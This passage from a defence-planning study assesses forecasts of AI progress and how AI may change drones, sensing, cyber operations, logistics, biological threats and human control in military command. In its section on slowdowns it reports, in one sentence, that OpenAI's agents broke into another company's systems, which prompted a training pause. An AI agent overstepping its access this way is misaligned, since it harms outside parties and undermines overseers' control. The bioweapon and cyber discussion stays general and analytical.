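Doublings may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 may reflect models moving through this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the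 logarithm of task length, so there is less reason to discount later gains.

The most important doubt for planners is whether the tests resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained, and it times people who know little about the project and who are therefore more like new contractors than experienced employees.

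In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

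Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If task length doubled every four months both on the tests and in real work, real work would lag by about 20 months. Naam argues that real work was also improving more slowly than the tests.

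### Computing power and algorithms

Besides time horizons, which measure what AI can do, analysts can track what goes into making it, mainly computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so developers could reach the same ability one year later with about a sixth of the computing power.

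Multiplying the two gives fifteenfold growth a year in what researchers call effective compute. This estimate is rough because companies use the chips they buy to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train new models. Effective compute also does not translate at a fixed rate into the length or difficulty of the tasks AI can do.

Outsiders don't know the inputs very well either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in ability, so an analyst who judged progress by the size of training runs would have missed much of it. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource"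 for AI research, so chip supply is worth tracking as a possible constraint even though it is a poor measure of ability.

### Expert surveys and a misquoted date

Surveys provide direct forecasts of the milestones that planners care about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060.

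When the same survey asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, yet the answers are 69 years apart, which suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording. The forecast also moved thirteen years in one year, which makes it a weak basis for a thirty-year plan.

Defence writers have also misquoted the survey by Grace and colleagues. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (Dear, 2024), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes the conditions forces may face between 2035 and 2050. It gives the survey's 50 per cent date as 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060", but thirteen years before 2060 is 2047, the date that Grace and colleagues report. Dear therefore places the milestone in the first five years of his period, when the correct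 date falls near the end.

Dear also equates the survey's milestone, outperforming people at every task, with "weak" AGI, a much lower bar that he describes elsewhere as matching the 75th percentile of human ability. His mistake is a reason to consult the original survey, but his argument relies mainly on public forecasting websites, which then pointed to weak AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032. The survey's estimate of 2047 deserves little weight in 2026 because the researchers answered before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

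### Forecasts built on AI speeding up AI research

The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that progress will accelerate because AI helps to build its successors. If a new model makes researchers faster, the next one arrives sooner and helps even more. A doubling time measured from past progress would then be too long to use in projections.

The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Their best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez, they attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

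Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that the material could help other AI developers. There are also rival explanations for the speed-up. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump in spring 2026 followed by growth at the old rate, but the internal models do not. METR did not think extra computing power explained the speed-up, whereas Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

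The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributor expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, even the contributor with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of reaching the 2027 milestone at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that even the people most worried about AI risks mostly expected the extreme outcomes to be a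 few years away.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that between March and October agents' success rate had risen from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

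Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. The length of task they could handle at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with rapid growth on real work, though researchers were also changing which tasks they gave the agents. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

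### The case for a slowdown

AI can speed up some parts of research without speeding up the rest. If it makes half of the work ten times faster and does nothing for the other half, the whole job takes 55 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. OpenAI's figures show this unevenness. In the November update, its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, and people still set the research priorities.

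Training methods may add to the unevenness. Developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the result. This is harder when the task is choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Chip supply could also slow progress, since its growth has already fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year.

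Companies or governments could also slow AI progress deliberately. In July 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Later restrictions on its most capable model cut that model's share of the computing power in the affected work by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, so controls on one system may slow progress by less than they appear to.

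None of this had shown up as a slowdown in measured ability by late 2026. METR has looked for a levelling-off in its time horizons and found none, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. Analysts therefore can't use the data to work out where a ceiling is. A slowdown at some point in the next thirty years is quite likely, but any date for it would be a guess.

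### Where "doubling every four months" came from

Official statements tend to leave out the conditions attached to these measurements. On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary and four senior colleagues wrote to everyone in UK defence about adopting AI. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), said that AI model capabilities were "now doubling every four months" but gave no source.

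The likely source is *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter that two other ministers sent to business leaders on 15 April. It reported the AI Security Institute's assessment that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The wording and the two-month gap make the link probable, though the defence letter doesn't confirm it.

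The UK AI Security Institute had measured only cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It capped how much text each model could process per task, had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, and had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Its earlier estimate of the doubling time was eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* applied that rate only to "some areas".

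Four months is still a reasonable round number for the doubling time in that kind of work. Two newer models had beaten the institute's 4.7-month trend, and its reading of METR's software data gave 4.2 months, or 4.0 with the newest model included. But "capabilities" in general have no unit that could double. Kendall and Jarvis had at least named the institute and were writing about cyber attacks. By June both details were missing, and a reader in logistics or personnel could easily have assumed the number applied to their own work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points.

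The defence letter also mentions a prediction that by the end of 2027 AI will do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. This prediction is better supported. From a task length of 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 106 hours by December 2027, or between two and three working weeks. A four-month doubling time gives more than thirteen working weeks. Both figures are for a 50 per cent success rate.

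### How far a projection can go

The same arithmetic shows where extrapolation stops being useful. An analyst might want to know when AI will be able to complete a task that takes a person a working year. That is about 2,000 hours, or 250 times as long as a one-day task of 8 hours, so going from one to the other takes about eight doublings. Eight doublings take 32 months if each takes four months, and 56 months if each takes seven.

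If the best public models reached one-day tasks in February 2026, the projected date is October 2028 at the faster rate and October 2030 at the slower one. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, which alone could move either date by over a year.

Changing the baseline moves the dates further. An analyst who wants 80 per cent success on real research work could start from Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI in October 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would then take about thirteen doublings, which gives a date of early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and spring 2034 if each takes seven. If growth continues, a capability developer planning for 2040 would have to consider year-long AI projects under any of these assumptions.

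Over thirty years, the calculation stops giving meaningful task lengths. At four months per doubling, there would be 90 doublings, a factor of about 10^27. Multiplying eight hours by this factor gives a task that would take one person about 10^24 years, while the universe is about 10^10 years old. A doubling time of seven months makes the factor about 400 billion times smaller, but the resulting task length is still meaningless.

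The measure would fail long before then. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into separate pieces, and few such tasks take a person decades. The measure also requires people to do the tasks for comparison, but METR already relied on estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on year-long tasks would take longer than the AI takes to improve.

An analyst can therefore extrapolate for perhaps three to five years, giving a range of dates and revising it at least once a year. The regularly updated brief on leading AI systems promised in the defence letter could supply the baseline, if it records the test and the success rate behind each number. For later years the analyst has to choose assumptions and state them openly. Growth might level off because skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to judgement, or it might continue until task length is no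 longer a useful measure for planners. It might also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. These assumptions matter more than any measured trend for about ten of the fourteen years in FOEs 2040 and twenty-five of the thirty-one in GST 7.

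## Judging the effect on military capability

A capability developer cannot tell from a projection of AI progress how much stronger an armed force will become. Someone still has to build the new ability into equipment, produce enough of it, train people to use it, and keep it working while an enemy tries to defeat it. Long-range studies tend to describe the ability and then the changed battlefield, with little about the steps between. It is safer to take one way AI could strengthen a force at a time, write out the steps involved, and look for evidence at each.

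### Cheaper mass

GST 7 expects mass-produced drones and autonomous systems to be used increasingly in military operations by 2055. FOEs 2040, also from the UK Ministry of Defence, goes further, saying that by 2040 uncrewed systems could become the main means of winning local superiority and that large numbers of cheap, often commercial machines may counter the most advanced ones. NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* says less on this subject but warns that high technology is no substitute for quantity.

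Cheap motors, cameras and radios make it possible to build a small armed drone for a few hundred dollars, so a commander can accept losing drones and send many. Pilots and radio links are then the scarce resources, and AI can reduce the need for both. Software that recognises a target can steer a drone over the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the link. Software that coordinates several drones lets one person manage them all.

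The war in Ukraine provides good evidence for the early steps. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones never reached their targets. FOEs 2040 came out a year later but still describes the current role of uncrewed systems as surveillance and "individual strike missions", so the ministry's account of current conditions was again out of date.

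AI accounts for only a small share of these results. Scharre visited Ukraine in 2024 and reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people were flying most of the drones remotely and depended completely on the communications link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, a hit takes between one and two drones on average instead of nearly seven. That would be a very large gain, but the figures come from wartime users and developers, not from a controlled trial.

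### An illustration with Lanchester's square law

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) and six colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined how AI might change the balance between quantity and quality. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they used a First World War-era model in which 950 simple drones beat a force of better ones. The model appears to be the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914.

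Suppose that force A has A units, each of which destroys enemy units at rate a, and that force B has B units, each of which destroys them at rate b. The losses are then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so force A wins if aA² is larger than bB². A force's strength is its unit quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

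The table works through an invented fight between 100 advanced drones and 200 cheap ones.

| Quality of each advanced drone, compared with a cheap one | Strength of the 100 | Strength of the 200 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 | 40,000 | Cheap force wins with 173 left |
| 3 times | 30,000 | 40,000 | Cheap force wins with 100 left |
| 4 times | 40,000 | 40,000 | Both forces wiped out |
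| 5 times | 50,000 | 40,000 | Advanced force wins with 45 left |

A force half the size of its opponent needs four times the quality to match it. A drone that costs ten times as much as another therefore has to be a hundred times as effective to match it on the same budget.

Several of Lanchester's assumptions fail for drones:

- **Every unit can find and attack every enemy unit.** If both sides are hiding and fire into areas instead of at targets, strength is roughly quality times number. A half-sized force then needs only twice the quality.
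- **Units go on firing until the enemy destroys them.** A one-way attack drone destroys itself, so 200 of them amount to 200 shots.
- **Losses come one at a time.** A jammer can disable every drone that uses the same frequency. If it stops 160 of the 200, the remaining 40 have a strength of 1,600, or 4 per cent of the original.
- **The whole force can fight at once.** With one pilot per drone and only 50 pilots, the owner of 200 drones has a strength of 2,500 at any moment.

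AI could matter most for the last two failures, because drones that need neither a pilot nor a radio link would come closer to the strength that the square law predicts. But when researchers fitted Lanchester's equations to daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes in the Second World War, no basic version, including the square law, fitted well. A planner can use the law to see why numbers matter so much, but not to decide how many drones to buy.

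### Wider sensing and harder concealment

FOEs 2040 considers it a "good bet" that advanced sensors and AI will make the places where forces fight increasingly transparent, meaning that this feature recurs in all five of its pathways. GST 7 makes a similar forecast but warns that cyberattacks and biased algorithms could create new confusion. NATO expects militaries to depend more on sensors but notes that constant surveillance could produce more data than staff can process.

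For sensing to change a battle, a sensor has to record the target, software or a person has to identify it, and a weapon has to arrive before the target moves. AI mainly improves the second step, where small errors have large effects. Suppose software scans a million patches of ground, 100 of which contain a vehicle. If it detects 95 per cent of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty patches, it produces 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 empty patches, nearly half the alerts are correct. But if the enemy then puts out 500 convincing decoys, only about one alert in seven is a real vehicle.

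Scharre therefore expects, in *Hyperwar*, that AI will make forces harder to hide, which will make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable. Burdette and colleagues likewise advise the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

By 2025 drones had made it extremely dangerous to move vehicles in the open within about fifteen kilometres of the front in Ukraine. Yet Ukraine was also able to surprise Russia during the war. In August 2024 it assembled a force and invaded Russia's Kursk region before Russia reacted. In June 2025 it used lorries to bring hidden drones close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and attacked the bombers parked there. Both operations succeeded largely because Russia misread what it could have seen. There is strong evidence that forces are hard to hide near the front, but not that surprise has become impossible in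 the war as a whole.

Some of the sensors in these studies are a long way from use. In FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence mentions quantum radars that could reveal stealth aircraft. It also mentions neutrino detectors, but acknowledges that they face significant physical barriers. NATO suggests that quantum sensors could detect submarines. This is worth watching because the UK carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines, though no public evidence suggests that such sensors are close.

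### Faster cyber attack and defence

In FOEs 2040, the ministry expects that a few people will be able to cause significant damage through cyberspace. GST 7 raises the possibility of a cyberattack that does damage "of existential proportions", particularly if AI widens what attackers can do. NATO expects many more attacks that stop short of war, but it also lists monitoring and defending networks among the current military uses of AI.

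An attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get into the network, move through it and then do something harmful. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch to correct it, and install the patch. AI can speed up most of the attacker's steps. It can also find flaws and write patches, but installing them still takes time because someone has to check that the system works afterwards. If installation takes twenty days and attackers need thirty to exploit a newly announced flaw, the defender is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the network is exposed for nineteen days. The problem is worse for ships and aircraft, which often run old software and need lengthy testing after any change.

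Tests had already shown AI's cyber abilities doubling every few months, and there is now evidence from real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, though the group broke into only a few. A year later, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these, though the count covers all kinds of unauthorised access.

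The British centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So the main change so far has been in volume, which has hurt poorly defended organisations most.

The implications for combat are much less clear. A criminal can attack whichever company has weak security, but a military planner needs to disable a particular, well-defended network at a particular time. NATO cites a Russian cyberattack, launched just before the 2022 invasion, that was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command. The attack disabled thousands of satellite modems, but Ukraine's forces found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

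Armed forces also create new targets when they adopt AI. The Atlantic Council argues that the weaknesses of military AI are similar in kind to existing cyber risks, but that the consequences grow once operations depend on AI. An enemy who corrupts the data behind a targeting system could do more harm than one who shuts down a website. In the long run AI may favour defenders, since developers can use it to remove flaws before they release software. That would help new systems sooner than the old ones that armed forces keep for decades.

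### Logistics, maintenance and weapons research

These studies contain little about logistics, although supply and repair determine how much of a force can fight. In GST 7 the ministry expected more automated transport, and 3D printing that would let forces operate further from their bases. NATO thinks AI could reduce weaknesses in supply. FOEs 2040 mentions "autonomous logistics swarms" only as something an opponent might mistake for preparations to attack.

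Predictive maintenance is the clearest case. Sensors record vibration or temperature, software estimates when a part will fail, and mechanics replace it beforehand. If better maintenance raises the number of aircraft ready to fly from 60 to 70 in a fleet of 100, the gain is equivalent to buying about 17 more aircraft at the old readiness rate. But a prediction doesn't help if there is no spare part. The US Government Accountability Office found in December 2022 that the American armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, even though it had been Pentagon policy for two decades. Large gains are plausible, but the services did not achieve them even though the technology was available for much of that time.

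AI's effect on weapons research could matter more in the long term. NATO expects AI that generates text, images and designs to transform research methods, and says the effects of AGI would be "even more revolutionary". OpenAI, which sells this capability, counts accelerating scientific discovery among the AI capabilities that matter most to governments. By 2026 AI was producing original mathematics and doing a growing share of the research at AI companies. Weapons programmes are mostly secret, so the public evidence falls well short of showing that AI has produced a new weapon.

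Design is also only part of developing a weapon. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, two of them spent on design. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.2 years, because engineers have to build prototypes, test them and set up production. The saving is much larger where the product is software, such as the code that guides a drone or recognises a new radar signal. This fits the earlier finding that people forecast information technologies more accurately than physical ones. A planner should expect frequent changes in what existing weapons can do well before many new kinds of weapon appear.

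### Biological and other weapons of mass effect

The ministry's GST 7 warns of biological weapons that target particular individuals, communities or food supplies more precisely. Its FOEs 2040 warns more generally that chemical, biological and radiological threats are likely to grow, and that armed groups could acquire capabilities once restricted to states. NATO makes the strongest claim, that synthetic bioweapons could in the long term become as harmful as nuclear weapons and that making them will probably not require the backing of a powerful state.

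AI would contribute mainly knowledge to a biological attack. It could help with planning and troubleshooting, and specialised models might help experts design more dangerous organisms. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill, and a way to produce and spread the agent. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

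The evidence on AI models' knowledge is worrying. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) tested models on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities. But a high score does not mean that a model can make a beginner competent in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners carried out laboratory tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models were more than a year old by December 2026, so a repeat with newer ones might give a different result.

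Defenders can use AI too. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. AI seems likely to matter less for the spread of nuclear weapons, because highly enriched uranium and plutonium remain hard to make and fairly hard to hide.

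NATO says it is not difficult to imagine home-made bioweapons becoming commonplace, but it bases this on the views of unnamed "commentators". No public evidence supports a forecast that strong. Still, a single successful attack could kill enough people to justify preparation, even if the chance of one is small.

### RAND Europe's classification of the risks

In March 2024 the UK's defence and foreign ministries commissioned a study of the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The result was *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024). The team had one month, and according to RAND it reviewed about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 people.

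The study's classification has three levels of impact:

- **Significant:** the issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war.
- **Severe:** it could put a country at a disadvantage in a conventional war.
- **Catastrophic:** it could lead to catastrophe or threaten human existence.

Black and colleagues apply these levels to ten priority issues. Three arise within a country: economic disruption, manipulated information, and changes in the productivity, mass and lethality of its forces. Six are international: the erosion of the rules-based order, AI-enabled repression, stronger non-state groups, and changes in the balance between attack and defence, in escalation and in nuclear stability. The tenth is the prospect of AGI, including AGI that is not aligned with human aims. An issue can fall into more than one level, and many could also be opportunities for a country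 that adapts quickly.

The levels describe how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. Black and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "uncertainty" would often be a better word than "risk". They also argue that debate focuses too much on AGI and autonomous weapons, though they include AGI among their priorities. The classification helps planners check that a plan covers more than conventional war. Planners also need to know how good the evidence is for each effect, which the next table shows for the mechanisms above. "Inferred" means that the steps are plausible and some have happened, while "speculative" means that at least one essential step has no good public evidence.

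| Mechanism | Observed by December 2026 | Inferred | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper mass | Cheap drones caused most Russian equipment losses in Ukraine | One person directing large swarms despite jamming | Uncrewed systems replacing most crewed forces |
| Sensing | Movement near the front became very dangerous | AI finding most forces across a whole region | Quantum sensors exposing submarines |
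| Cyber | Attacks became faster, cheaper and more frequent | AI-assisted attacks disabling military networks in war | Damage on an existential scale |
| Logistics and maintenance | Prediction tools in use, with limited progress | Many more aircraft and vehicles ready to fight | Supply chains that need almost no people |
| Weapons research | Faster work on software and mathematics | Frequent upgrades to guidance and jamming | New classes of weapon within months |
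| Biological weapons | AI outscoring experts on laboratory questions | Less expertise needed for an attack | Home-made weapons becoming commonplace |

### Whether technology decides outcomes

RAND Europe's framework separates a country's potential for advantage (its raw strengths and weaknesses) from its propensity (its ability to turn them into performance). Most of the evidence about AI concerns potential, so it does not establish that performance will follow.

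NATO calls technological advantages "increasingly determinant of battlefield success" and cites recent American efforts to stop China gaining a technological lead as support. Those efforts are evidence that governments believe technology wins wars, but not that the belief is correct.

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, accuses the alliance of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society from outside. The article argues that institutions, culture and law shape technology in turn. It also criticises NATO for not disclosing how many experts it surveyed or how it chose them, and for neglecting abrupt changes such as artificial superintelligence.

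The charge of determinism is only partly fair. NATO discusses public trust, regulation, dependence on private companies and the difficulty of making 32 armed forces work together, and it says that geopolitical competition and technology drive each other. The complaint about superintelligence is stronger, because a study that looks ahead to 2045 should do more than mention AGI in passing. But the author proposes remedies, including drawing on indigenous and feminist perspectives, without giving an example of a forecast they would change.

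The British studies are more cautious about technology. The ministry noted in GST 7 that weaker countries fighting at home have often beaten major powers, and that training and morale would remain critical. FOEs 2040 says that keeping a technological lead will probably be difficult. James Black, who led the RAND Europe study, similarly argued in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) that social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors would shape AI's effect on the military balance along with technical ones.

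Military history strongly supports this view. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the French and their allies had, largely because it combined them better with aircraft, infantry and radio. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces has mattered more than their equipment since the First World War. Armies that spread out, used cover and combined different arms could survive increasingly lethal weapons, while others suffered heavy losses. Biddle made a similar argument about Ukraine in 2023, before drones caused most equipment losses there, so the later fighting is a harder test of his argument.

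Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that new methods spread unevenly because armed forces are slow to adopt those that cost a lot or require deep changes in organisation. He applied this thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a single weapon. If commercial AI transfers easily to military use, rivals will copy it and the leader's advantage will be short, but the advantage may last longer if the technology needs a lot of adaptation. Chatham House (2026) sees signs that the advantage will be short, suggesting that high defence spending and a boom in AI with both civilian and military uses may help smaller powers catch up.

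Opponents also adapt. After jamming made many radio-controlled drones useless in Ukraine, both sides flew drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Troops responded by hanging nets over roads. None of these steps required advanced AI, and each made the previous one less effective. An advantage that lasts a few months can win a battle, but it is a poor basis for planning to 2055.

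Military capability also depends on production. Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. NATO cites the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, as a sign that the United States has understood the value of quantity. At Ukraine's rate of loss, 3,000 drones would have lasted about nine days. GST 7 rightly treats the ability to replace losses faster than an opponent as part of military power. By its figures, China mined about 140,000 of the world's 243,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2020. Drone motors need magnets made from these metals, so a country could lead in AI and still run short of drones.

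The best counterargument is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Tanks needed new factories, new regiments and a generation of officers who understood them, whereas much of AI is software that runs on existing equipment and takes instructions in ordinary language. It can also write the code that connects old systems and help to train their users. Ukrainian units changed their drones and tactics within months, far faster than the armies of the 1920s and 1930s learned to use tanks.

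But Ukraine was fighting for survival, and peacetime forces have much less reason to hurry. The slow progress of predictive maintenance is a more typical example, although AI was far less capable for most of that period. AI can draft a safety case or a training course in an afternoon, but it can't build a factory or make a commander trust the result. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists adoption problems and dependence on others among the obstacles to turning a lead in AI into geopolitical dominance. RAND researchers have also argued that countries which adopt advanced AI later but manage its risks better could overtake those that adopt it first.

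AI will therefore probably shorten adoption times most for software used in offices and headquarters, and least for anything that needs new factories or new kinds of unit. For each mechanism, an analyst should give one date for when a system could first do the job and a later one for when a force could use it in large numbers against an opponent who has had time to adapt. An analyst who mistakes the first date for the second will predict AI's military effects too early, even if the forecast of AI progress is right.

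## Judging the effect on command and decision-making

AI's effect on a headquarters is harder to measure than its effect on weapons. A drone hits its target or misses, but a commander who follows poor advice may never learn what better advice would have achieved. Analysts can judge the effect more easily by splitting a decision into steps and asking what changes when people hand each one to a machine.

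| Step | What AI can do | What changes when people delegate it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and fusing intelligence | Combine images, signals and reports into one picture | People see only what the software kept |
| Assessing | Estimate what an opponent is doing and why | Staff may not know how strong the evidence is |
| Proposing options | Draft and compare courses of action | The commander picks from a list that a machine wrote |
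| Choosing | Recommend or select an option | The person responsible may not have weighed the alternatives |
| Acting | Direct weapons, move supplies, send orders | Mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them |

The steps before choosing and acting, such as listing the options, can settle the outcome, but they get less public debate. In one part of a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models whether a country should cooperate with an arms-control agreement or refuse. When a small sample of these questions also offered "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time to propose cooperation with conditions. A commander who approves every decision has little control if the best option is left off the list.

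Armed forces have already delegated much of the early work. The American Maven Smart System finds possible targets in images and other data and passes them to commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. These comparisons measure speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct.

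### From in the loop to out of it

In FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence gives each stage of the handover from people to machines a name.

1. **Human in the loop:** a person approves each machine action.
2. **Human on the loop:** the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it.
3. **Human starting the loop:** a person launches the process, which then runs by itself. The ministry does not define this term, but that is the natural reading.
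4. **Human out of the loop:** in some circumstances, no person takes part at all.

Going beyond supervision depends on the condition that AI "verifiably outperforms humans".

These labels are a poor guide to how much control people have. An officer who must approve 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. Someone supervising a system that acts 100 times a minute has 0.6 seconds per action, enough to catch only a glaring mistake. Commanders also exercise control beforehand, by deciding how certain the software must be. Kahn and colleagues make this point about Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

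Which people are in the loop also matters. The ministry expects widely dispersed units to rely on AI when they lose contact with headquarters. Soldiers in such a unit might still approve every shot while their headquarters has no say. A capability developer therefore needs to state, for each task and each step, who can intervene and how long they have to do so.

### What verification would require

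The ministry's condition is hard to meet. Suppose trained officers make the wrong call in 2 per cent of cases and a machine does so in 1 per cent. By a standard statistical calculation, a test would need about 2,300 comparable cases for each to detect the difference reliably. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine makes a disastrous error less than once in 10,000 decisions, testers would need to observe about 30,000 decisions without such an error.

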